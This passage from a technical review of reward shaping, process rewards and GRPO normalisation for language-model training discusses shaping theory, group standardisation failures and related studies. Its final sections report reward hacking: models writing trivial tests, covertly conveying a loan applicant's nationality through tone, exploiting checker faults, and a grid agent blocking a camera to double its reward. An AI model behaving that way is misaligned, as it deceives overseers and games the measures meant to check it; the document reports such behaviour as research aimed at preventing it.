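The well-chosen potential more than halves the number of responses needed, and the badly chosen one quadruples it. Here, any potential between 0 and 1.1, which is twice the average reward, is better than none. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives a similar threshold for a one-step task, where shaping increases the variance if the potential is more than twice the reward of every action. It adds that this can easily happen when the potential is the value function of an optimal policy and the policy being trained is still weak.

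A PRM that estimates a much stronger model's success rate could cause the same problem, even if its estimates are perfectly accurate. If the stronger model always solves a problem and the policy solves it 5% of the time, the potential of the prompt is 1. The average squared credit is then 0.95, compared with 0.05 without shaping, so the updates are far noisier.

Most training algorithms already subtract a baseline, so a potential has less to improve. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is close to ideal for the first step but less suitable later. Suppose half the group succeeds, and one response has reached a prefix from which the model succeeds 95% of the time. Subtracting the group mean gives the next step an average squared credit of 0.25, while subtracting 0.95 gives about 0.05. PPO's value network learns a separate baseline for every prefix. With shaping, it learns V(s) − Φ(s),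 where V(s) is the policy's success rate from prefix s. The credit becomes R − Φ(s) − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = R − V(s), so the potential cancels once the network is accurate.

### A head start for value estimates

Potentials can help more when an algorithm updates its estimates from other estimates (bootstrapping). Q-learning, for example, keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each action, without waiting for the final outcome, it moves that action's entry towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate at the next state.

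*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives potential-based rewards, and the other receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The paper proves that, given the same experiences, the two learners' entries change by the same amounts at every update. If action probabilities depend only on the differences between entries, as they do under the usual exploration rules, the learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, so shaping has the same effect as a different initial guess.

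A good initial estimate can make learning much faster. Suppose the potential is 0.55 at the prompt, 0.6 after X and 0.5 after Y, and each update replaces the old estimate. The second learner starts with 0.55 for both openings. The first time it tries X, its estimate for X rises to 0.6, before the model has written an answer. Policy-gradient training on full returns needed about a hundred responses to detect the same difference. But if the potential after Y is 0.9, the learner prefers Y at first and has to correct this preference from outcomes.

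How much shaping helps also depends on the learner's initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shaping on a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal value function as the potential. Even with this potential, whether the agent could easily recognise good moves depended entirely on its initial Q-values. Wiewiora had warned that a potential can produce initial values so low that the agent takes exponentially long to find the goal for the first time.

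Language models trained with policy gradients have no such table, but PPO's value network can benefit in a similar way. If the network's output starts near zero, adding Φ to the reward makes PPO behave at first as if its value estimates were Φ.

### Shorter credit reduces noise but adds bias

PPO usually computes advantages with a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With γ = 1, it starts from the differences

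δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where V is now the value network's estimate. Schulman and colleagues point out that δ_t is the shaped reward with V as the potential. The credit for step t is δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later terms.

At λ = 1, the sum telescopes to the return minus a baseline, so errors in V add no bias. At λ = 0, each step gets credit only for its own difference. This removes the noise from everything that happens later, but the average update is generally correct only if V is correct. If V is exact, a single sample of each opening shows that X is worth 0.05 more than average and Y 0.05 less.

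If V is wrong, the shorter credit can favour the wrong opening. Suppose V equals the PRM's scores, 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y, and the model answers straight after the opening. Leaving out the prompt's value, which is the same for both, the average credits are

- 0.5(1 − λ) + 0.6λ for X
- 0.9(1 − λ) + 0.5λ for Y.

X gets more credit only if λ is above 0.8. With twenty filler steps before the answer, λ must be above about 0.989, because the correction from the outcome shrinks at every step. A value network can remove such errors over time by learning from outcomes, but a frozen PRM used in its place cannot. The potential's accuracy therefore matters most where the potential offers the largest gains.

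### When every sampled response fails

Developers often want step rewards for hard problems, where a whole group of responses may fail. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time.

Potential-based shaping gives every failed response the same total, −Φ(prompt), so the theorem does not cover a reward that scores some failed responses higher than others. If the model never solves the problem, the average policy-gradient update is zero with or without shaping. An exact potential for that policy is zero at every prefix, so it provides no information.

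Individual steps can still get different credit. Suppose a failed response starts at a potential of 0.5 and its first step raises it to 0.8.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Credit with full returns | Credit for own change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good opening | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2. Harmless remark | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3. Mistake | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 4. Wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

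When every step in a failed response is credited with the full return, a harmless remark gets as much blame as the mistake that caused the failure. Successful responses correct this on average, but a group in which every response fails has no successes to correct it. Crediting each step with the change in potential it produces identifies the mistake immediately, provided the potential is right. To get a potential that varies on problems the policy cannot solve, a developer needs a source other than the policy's own success rate, such as the success rates of a separate prover policy.

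### A proof checker as the source of step rewards

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) takes its step rewards from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. When a proof fails, Lean reports which tactic caused the first error.

If the proof is correct, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average outcome reward from each score and add the result to GRPO's advantage on the first token of the tactic. When all four attempts in a group fail, GRPO alone provides no signal, but these scores still penalise tactics from the first error onward twice as much as those before it.

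The training set had 10,000 problems. The test sets were MiniF2F, which contains formalised competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model STP-Lean solved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
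| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| The same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| The same as the third row, with later tactic scores summed | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

Adding tactic scores to the outcome reward beat the outcome reward alone by 1.2 to 1.4 points in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On a second model, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 points. The reported standard deviations are as high as 1 point, so the individual gains are weak evidence. Kim and Yun's training curves show the outcome reward reaching a higher level with tactic scores, but they do not report how much training this saved.

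The fourth row casts doubt on how much the step information contributed. In that version, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, so the score no longer depends on where Lean found the error. It only repeats the outcome on the first token of each tactic, without GRPO's standardisation. This version still kept most of the gain on MiniF2F and, with 32 attempts, did slightly better than the full method. The location of the error may have helped on ProofNet, where the full method was about a point better.

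These scores are not potential-based in the sense of the theorem. Kim and Yun construct a potential for each finished proof by working backwards from zero at the end. The potential of the prompt then depends on the proof that follows, so it is not a function of the prefix. They do not claim that the method preserves the optimum. A correct proof also earns more total reward if it has more tactics, although average proof length stayed stable in training.

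Lean reliably checks whether a step is valid, but a valid step can still be useless. In one failed proof, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that could not handle the remaining goal. The substitutions were valid, so they received only the smaller penalty.

### The same guidance as a potential and as a direct reward

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, compared a potential with an unrestricted reward on simulated robot tasks. A model that processes images and text judged which of two camera images was closer to the goal, and a second model learned a score from these judgements. They used the score either as a potential or as an extra reward at every time step, both times alongside a reward for reaching the goal. The Lean study doesn't make this comparison. Cheng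 and colleagues' runs needed only about 30% as many training steps, but they don't make it either, because their minimum-score reward changes the optimum.

With the goal reward alone, many runs never reached the goal. The potential sped up learning on all five main tasks. On the two simpler ones, every run approached the best policy within 200,000 time steps. The direct reward helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. Each result is the average of five runs.

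The judgements were often wrong. On a button-pressing task, their accuracy was 59%, yet the potential outperformed a reward designed by people. In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko used a judge whose error rate they controlled. Learning sped up once accuracy reached about 60%, and the agent still learned the task when every judgement was reversed. Their learning algorithm bootstraps, so a potential can guide the agent before its first success. These learning speeds are therefore weak evidence of what a potential would add to GRPO.

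*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses a task closer to a language-model agent's work. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, must identify one of four hidden targets. It can call six tools that return noisy clues, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The task is simple enough that the optimal policy can be computed exactly.

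Wu and colleagues trained one group of models on the outcome reward and another on the outcome reward plus a potential-based term. The potential was mainly the probability that the best current guess was correct, with a penalty for earlier calls, and it was zero at the end of the episode. A third group received an immediate reward for each call that made the answer seem more certain, with no credit for later gains. They then compared the models' choices in 1,024 situations where the optimal action differed from what a planner looking only one call ahead would choose.

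The models trained on outcomes chose the optimal action 88.7% of the time, those trained with the potential 87.9%, and those trained with the immediate reward 11.4%. The average return was 0.752 with the potential and 0.710 with the immediate reward. The potential left the final behaviour almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the potential made learning faster.

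The third group differed from the second in both its reward and its credit rule. A further experiment used the same step reward throughout, which was the change in the probability of the best guess after allowing for cost. It varied only how much credit a call received for later changes.

| Discount on later changes | Optimal action chosen (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 0.725 |
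| 0.7 | 49.0 | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | 84.3 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 87.9 | 0.750 |

This discount plays the same role as λ in Schulman and colleagues' method, but the potential here is never updated from the outcome. The probabilities used for the potential were exact, but they measured the model's chance of being right if it answered immediately. A tool that mainly shows which tool to call next may add little to that chance, so a model credited only for immediate changes would get little reward for using it.

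## Can group standardisation undo the guarantee?

The theorem on potential-based shaping is about expected returns, but GRPO updates on standardised rewards. Subtracting the group's mean acts as a harmless baseline. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the size of an update depend on how much the rewards in that group differ, which can turn a tiny process reward into a large one.

Suppose four responses to a problem all fail, and their process rewards add up to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 times a weight λ. The mean is 0.3λ and the standard deviation about 0.22λ, so λ cancels. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. (Implementations add a small constant, often a millionth, to the standard deviation, so λ matters again only when the spread is about that small.)

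In a group with mixed outcomes, λ still works as intended. If λ is 0.1 and the fourth response is correct, the rewards are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 1.06, and the advantages are −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. The process reward hardly separates the three failures. Lowering λ therefore weakens the process reward in mixed groups but leaves it at full strength in groups where every response failed.

Groups in which every response succeeds have the same problem. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies, adds 0.2 times a quality score to the success reward. It compares each attempt's reward with the mean of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation, because that would largely cancel the 0.2.

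### Equal totals and pooled steps

If GRPO standardises the total reward of each response, shaping with a potential that ends at zero doesn't change the advantages. The shaping adds the same total to every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and the standard deviation stays the same. Four failed responses, for example, all get an advantage of 0, just as they would without shaping.

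This protection can fail when the algorithm standardises individual steps. Suppose a group contains four failures, two that open with X and two with Y, each followed directly by a wrong answer. With the PRM's score as the potential, X gets +0.5λ and the wrong answer after it gets −0.5λ, while Y gets +0.9λ and the wrong answer after it gets −0.9λ. The eight step rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.73λ, so the standardised rewards are 0.69 for X and 1.24 for Y at any λ. If each step is credited only with its own standardised reward, the update favours Y, although the group contains no evidence about which opening works better.

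*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) credits steps in this way for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It standardises the step rewards separately, multiplies them by a coefficient α and adds them to the outcome advantage. Standardisation doesn't cancel α because α is applied afterwards. But steps whose rewards barely differ still get advantages as large as steps whose rewards differ a lot.

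The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also counts later step rewards, so both openings in the example get zero. This works only if the prompt's potential is also zero. If it is 0.5, and a group has one response of 5 steps and one of 15, each response has a total of −0.5λ and the mean step reward is −0.05λ. Subtracting that mean adds 0.05λ to every step, which changes the totals to −0.25λ for the short response and +0.25λ for the long one, so a previously harmless potential now rewards padding. Cheng and colleagues' first baseline favoured shorter responses instead, because their average step reward was positive.

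### An agent that learned to be predictable

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the largest test of this problem. At every step, the agents had to predict their next observation, including their location and the state of any containers there. A program compared each prediction with what happened and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The process reward was λ times the change in Φ since the previous step, with λ normally 0.1. Completing a task in ALFWorld, the household text game, earned a reward of 10.

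The changes telescope, so an episode can gain or lose at most 0.1 in total. The success rate of the policy with the highest return is therefore at most 2 percentage points below the best attainable.

Wang says the theorem does not apply because the reward's potential depends on the policy's own predictions, so the same room can have different potentials. But if the state includes the whole history, the predictions are part of the state, and the reward breaks the theorem's conditions only because the potential does not return to zero when the episode ends.

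Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and standardised all the steps in a group together, so four episodes of up to 50 steps made a pool of up to 200 samples. A standardised value can reach about 14 in a pool of 200, compared with at most 1.5 in a pool of four. In failed groups, Wang measured both positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

Wang's first proposition covers the cancellation of λ when the reward includes a penalty for invalid actions. In a group where every episode fails, episode i has the reward C + λsᵢ − pᵢ, where C is the shared task reward, sᵢ the total change in prediction score and pᵢ the penalty. If the process rewards vary much more than the penalties, the advantage approaches (sᵢ − s̄)/σ_s, which does not depend on λ. Here s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the sᵢ. When Wang trained a model with 4 billion parameters at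 λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages in failed groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less.

The study lists 74 training runs, and Wang registered predictions before the runs finished. One prediction, that smaller models would collapse sooner, was only partly right. Success in ALFWorld reached zero at step 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 65 for the 8-billion model and step 85 for the 4-billion model, while the models' accuracy at predicting what they would see next approached 100%. After its collapse, the smallest model repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model. An agent that stays where it is can easily predict what it will see next. The study's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that only wants to avoid surprise would not sit in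 a dark room.

Training moved the model to a collapsed policy with a much lower return. At step 25, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 34.4% of the time, which contributes about 3.4 to the average return per episode, while a failed episode has a return of at most 0.1. A guarantee about which policy has the highest return therefore could not have prevented the collapse.

The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 ALFWorld games.

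| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 42.9 |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7 |
| With the prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9 |
| Without the prediction reward, no division | 57.9 |
| With the prediction reward, failed groups left out | 40.7 |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The prediction reward brought no measurable gain, since the agent did at least as well without it. The number of games alone gives every figure except the 0.7 a margin of error of about 8 points, so the ranking of the healthy runs means little. Removing the division 70 steps after a collapse did not help. By then every episode failed and nearly every prediction was right, so there was almost nothing left to learn from.

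Amplification alone does not explain a complete collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not learn to raise, success fell only to 23.4%, about half the baseline in the same evaluation. PPO, which does not standardise within groups, also avoided the collapse, as did a method that divides by the whole batch's standard deviation.

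On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one. Removing the division brought success back up to 59.4% in the small version. WebShop gives partial credit, so groups with identical task rewards are rare and the proposition does not apply directly. Wang argues that the prediction scores varied more than the task scores, but did not log how much each contributed to the total spread.

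This evidence comes from one author, Wang, who used one family of models, one agent framework and a quarter of the usual training budget, and ran most of the variants only once. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the collapse, which was large and recurred across eleven runs. But no run used a potential that ended at zero. With pooled steps, that change might not have helped, because standardisation could still amplify the changes in potential within an episode.

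### Phantom advantages

Some training methods already discard the groups that cause the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two common variants of GRPO by how they treat the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it. DAPO drops groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples replacements.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) showed that DAPO's protection depends on one software setting. If the filter checks total reward instead of correctness, a failed group with varied process rewards looks informative and stays in the batch. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages", and produced them by subtracting up to 0.3 from each response's reward depending on its length, whether or not the answer was correct. This penalty applied to whole responses and did not come from a PRM, but standardisation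 treats unequal totals the same way whatever their source.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows its average accuracy over four runs after 40 updates.

| Groups discarded | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0 |
| Those with equal outcomes | 75.4 |

In the first two cases, the responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Such short responses are not optimal even with the length penalty, because the model's average return at the start was at least 0.715 − 0.3 = 0.415, while a model that is right 4% of the time can earn at most 0.04.

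Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the order of responses within a group, but it changes how much each group counts. In Yu's worked example, a failed group has rewards between −0.30 and −0.05. Without division, its advantages reach about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 for a mixed group. With division, the failed group's advantages reach ±1.4. Shorter failures on hard problems then count as much as correct answers on easier ones, and because the same model answers both, a habit learned on the hard problems can spread to the easier ones.

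Yu repeated the comparison in DAPO's public training code, changing only the filter setting. Final accuracy was 16.0% when the filter used the total reward and 76.3% when it used correctness. The correctness run sampled an extra batch in 29 of 40 updates to replace discarded groups, while the total-reward run never did. A developer could treat a count of zero extra batches as a warning sign, since the wrong setting produces no error message.

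On harder problems from MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 0% without the correctness filter and reached 64.7% with it. Without the division, it reached between 63.9% and 67.5% under all three filter settings. Each result comes from a single run. In two other single-run tests, the process reward favoured either long wrong answers or wrong answers in the expected format, and it did no visible damage over 40 updates. A padded or formatted response can still contain a correct answer, but a three-token response is usually too short to.

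A developer can also restrict the process signal after standardising it. *Mosaic* (2026), which trains agents over several sessions, removes positive process signals from groups in which every attempt failed and keeps the negative ones. In other groups, the process signal can shrink an outcome advantage to zero but cannot reverse its sign.

### Mixing several rewards

Standardising the sum of the outcome and process rewards can also make the outcome's contribution very small. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the process rewards have a standard deviation of 5 and are unrelated to correctness. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation of about 5 leaves an average gap of only 0.2 between correct and wrong answers. Standardising the outcome reward alone gives a gap of 2.

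Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call this "channel contamination". Their method, PASS, standardises the process, outcome and format rewards separately within each group. Step scores often don't line up with the decisions they are meant to credit, so PASS also joins neighbouring stretches with similar scores and gives each joined stretch one credit. Adding up later scores can encourage very long or very short responses, so PASS divides by length. They report higher accuracy than GRPO in mathematics and on questions that require several facts, whether they use a PRM or a signal from a stronger model.

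Separate standardisation protects the outcome part in mixed groups, but it still amplifies the process part in failed groups. In failed groups the outcome part is zero, and the process part is scaled to its usual size however little the responses differ. Wang tried separate standardisation with the prediction reward and capped its contribution at λ. The agent did not collapse, but two runs ended at 27.9% and 32.1%, below the matching baselines of 42.9% and 40.7%. The capped process advantages were about 0.07, smaller than the 0.10 in the healthy run without division, so their size alone does not explain the lower scores. PAPO avoids the problem in failed groups by standardising process scores over correct responses only.

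### The process reward already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (ICML 2026) that GRPO, even with only an outcome reward, contains information about individual steps whenever responses in a group begin with the same tokens. The updates for each shared token add up to the same total as if the token had received the average reward of the responses that contain it, standardised like any other reward. That average estimates the chance of success from the shared prefix, much as sampled continuations do.

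The proof rearranges a sum. It assumes that every token has equal weight and that the algorithm makes one update per batch. Because the implied process reward comes from outcomes alone, it adds no incentive other than to succeed. With shaped rewards, it is amplified too. If the two lower-scoring failures in the first example share one opening step and the two higher-scoring failures share another, those steps get average advantages of −0.89 and +0.89 at any λ.

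Shared beginnings are common. With groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had none, although a single shared token is enough to count.

The flaw Sullivan and Koller identify is that the update to a beginning grows with the number of responses that share it. In their example, three of six responses start with the same tokens and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared beginning averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the update makes it less likely, even though the best response starts that way. This effect is three times as strong because three responses contain the beginning. When a shared beginning has a good average, the increase in its likelihood is multiplied in the same way, which discourages the model from exploring others.

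This is a problem for learning, but it doesn't change the optimum, because the best response still has the highest reward. The negative credit correctly reflects how the current policy performs after that beginning. Counting a beginning three times also helps a sampled update follow the expected reward, since common beginnings contribute more to it. Sullivan and Koller's remedy divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. This weakens the push without reversing it, and makes the update follow the expected reward less closely.

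In a small artificial task with one best path among mostly bad neighbours, models trained with the remedy found that path more often than with ordinary GRPO in all six settings. In one setting, the model trained with GRPO had stopped producing the best path by the end of training, while the one trained with the remedy produced it 75% of the time. On five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 55.8% with the remedy and 48.4% with GRPO, or 57.4% and 53.9% when a KL penalty was added. For a small Llama model, the remedy raised the score by 1.6 points without the penalty and lowered it by 0.2 points with it. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

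### The case for dividing

For outcome rewards, dividing by the standard deviation may speed up learning. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as a step size that adapts to each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO's average update is the ordinary policy gradient divided by this value. The division keeps the update's direction but doubles its size at p = 0.5 and increases it about sevenfold at p = 0.02.

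Larger steps are safe where the gradient changes slowly. Ge and colleagues prove that the gradient's rate of change for a problem is at most a constant times p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving it. Problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails can therefore take larger steps. Their bound on how fast training converges improves when 2.5 times the average standard deviation is below 1, and in one of their runs this product fell to 0.47. The proof assumes 0/1 rewards, one correct answer per problem, exact gradients and no interference between problems. In their experiments, the last assumption roughly held at first but held less well as training continued.

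After 300 updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 3 points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones when training divided by each group's standard deviation than when it only subtracted the mean. The gap then narrowed. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, on a training set it had largely solved, showed no clear difference. Ge and colleagues expected this, because the division helps only when the remaining problems differ in difficulty.

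The two accounts are consistent because the spread in rewards comes from different sources. With 0/1 rewards, a group in which every answer fails has no spread and produces no update. In a group of eight with both successes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates. When the reward is an average of 40 people's votes, the same division can amplify a single vote fortyfold. One such run diverged, but another model trained normally once the length of its answers was controlled, so the fortyfold case is an extreme.

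When process rewards are added, the standard deviation of a failed group no longer reflects p, so the argument for larger steps does not apply. The steps become largest where the group holds no information about correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with graded rewards for whole responses. Standardising gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and training improved faster without dividing by the standard deviation.

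Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for varied answers and calculated that the division shifts the probabilities of answers at the end of training by up to 0.19. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

A developer can standardise only the outcome reward, which keeps the adaptive step for outcomes, and add the process reward after subtracting its group mean but without dividing by its standard deviation. In the group of four failures, λ = 0.01 would then give advantages between −0.003 and 0.003 instead of between −1.34 and 1.34. Process rewards whose totals differ between responses could still change the optimum, but λ would again limit how much.

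## Is the outcome-optimal policy always worth preserving?

Potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy earns the most outcome reward. If that reward comes from a program that checks only final answers, the policy may rely on lucky guesses or on faults in the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives examples of such faults, including a checker that accepts the first number in a response and one that treats printed text as proof that code works. Shaping preserves a policy that exploits these faults as reliably as one that reasons well, so a developer may want a process reward that changes which policy is optimal.

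Whether a lucky guess counts as a fault depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. A correct guess is enough for someone who needs only a number, but the flawed steps are a problem for someone who wants to build on the argument.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

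*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models skip the reasoning that a problem is supposed to test. Language models voted on whether a solution replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. These shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

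They compared eleven models on the harder problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the lowest share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut, at 8.2%. GPT-4.1, a deliberately weak reference, had the highest, at 44.1%, and the next highest was 28.8%.

The voting models agreed with human experts on about 75% of a test sample. They missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut, so the lowest figures may be too high, even though Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

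A shortcut in this sense can still justify its answer. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding them proves the answer, unlike guessing a formula from a few small cases.

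They also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. About three fifths of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers that used shortcuts, and the rest came from losing correct answers that were free of them.

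Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers causes the behaviour, because a guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than giving up. They did not test this with a training experiment. In two of the three model families they followed, newer versions took fewer shortcuts.

A reward for correct steps would be a poor remedy for shortcuts. Among solutions with correct answers, a step checker found no error in 14.7% of those with shortcuts but flagged 53.0% of those without. A shortcut such as numerical search can be free of mistakes, while an otherwise sound derivation often contains a small one.

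### A checker that accepts a wrong method

Suppose a problem asks for a formula and a proof, but the checker reads only the formula. The model can use a standard derivation, guess the formula from small cases, or write a valid but unfamiliar proof. An overseer who scores the methods rightly distrusts the guess, but does not recognise that the unfamiliar proof is valid.

| | Standard derivation | Guess | Unfamiliar proof |
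|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the checker accepts the answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a valid solution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Overseer's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected return with potential-based shaping | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.7 |
| Expected return with a correctness gate, weight 1 | **1.14** | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Expected return with a correctness gate, weight 0.25 | 0.74 | **0.84** | 0.75 |
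| Credit for the choice of method under step approval | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Potential-based shaping makes the guess optimal however the overseer scores it. An additive correctness gate relies on the same checker, so the guess also passes the gate. The gate makes the derivation optimal only if the weight on the overseer's score is above about 0.53. Step approval, which credits the choice of method with the overseer's score alone, makes the derivation optimal. None of the three methods makes the unfamiliar proof optimal, although it produces valid solutions most often.

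*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot solve this problem using the checker's verdicts alone. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, one valid and one invalid. If their validity were reversed, the verdicts and everything else recorded in training would stay the same. A correction that reduces invalid answers in the first case would therefore reduce valid ones in the second. Guaranteeing fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers requires outside information about correctness. An overseer or an audit of a sample of responses can supply it. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to reverse a decline in correctness that training on the checker had caused.

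### Supervising the process for its own sake

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that developers should supervise how a system works instead of what it achieves. They compared such a system to a space telescope, which engineers expect to work because they understand its parts and deployment plan, even though they have not watched many similar telescopes succeed.

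Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons. The first is that some important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have no outcomes that a developer could train on. The second is that as systems become more capable, they will eventually find ways to raise any outcome measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on the final result could "almost always do better", at least on any one metric.

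Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each prefix s, it trains the model to choose the step a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Rewards that arrive later do not count towards the step. In earlier examples, omitting later rewards let own-step credit favour the wrong opening, but MONA omits them on purpose, so that a step that only prepares a later exploit earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it.

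Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the reward for passing did not count towards the test-writing step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on thorough tests not used in training.

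In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model never named the nationality, but it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's score but did not change the MONA model's score.

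In the third task, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. It could collect the reward twice if it first blocked a camera with another box. The agent trained with MONA did not learn this exploit, but agents that took more of the later rewards into account did. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which also brought it closer to learning the exploit.

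### What approval can and cannot replace

The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also based the approval on the decision a frozen model made from the rewritten text. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model acted on it. The same problem affects a PRM trained on sampled continuations if a flawed checker grades them. A perfect PRM of this kind would score the guess in the example at 0.8, the highest of the three methods.

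Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, so short-sighted training need not limit what a model can achieve. But the theorem concerns the measured reward, so if the checker is flawed, this kind of approval would bring the exploit back.

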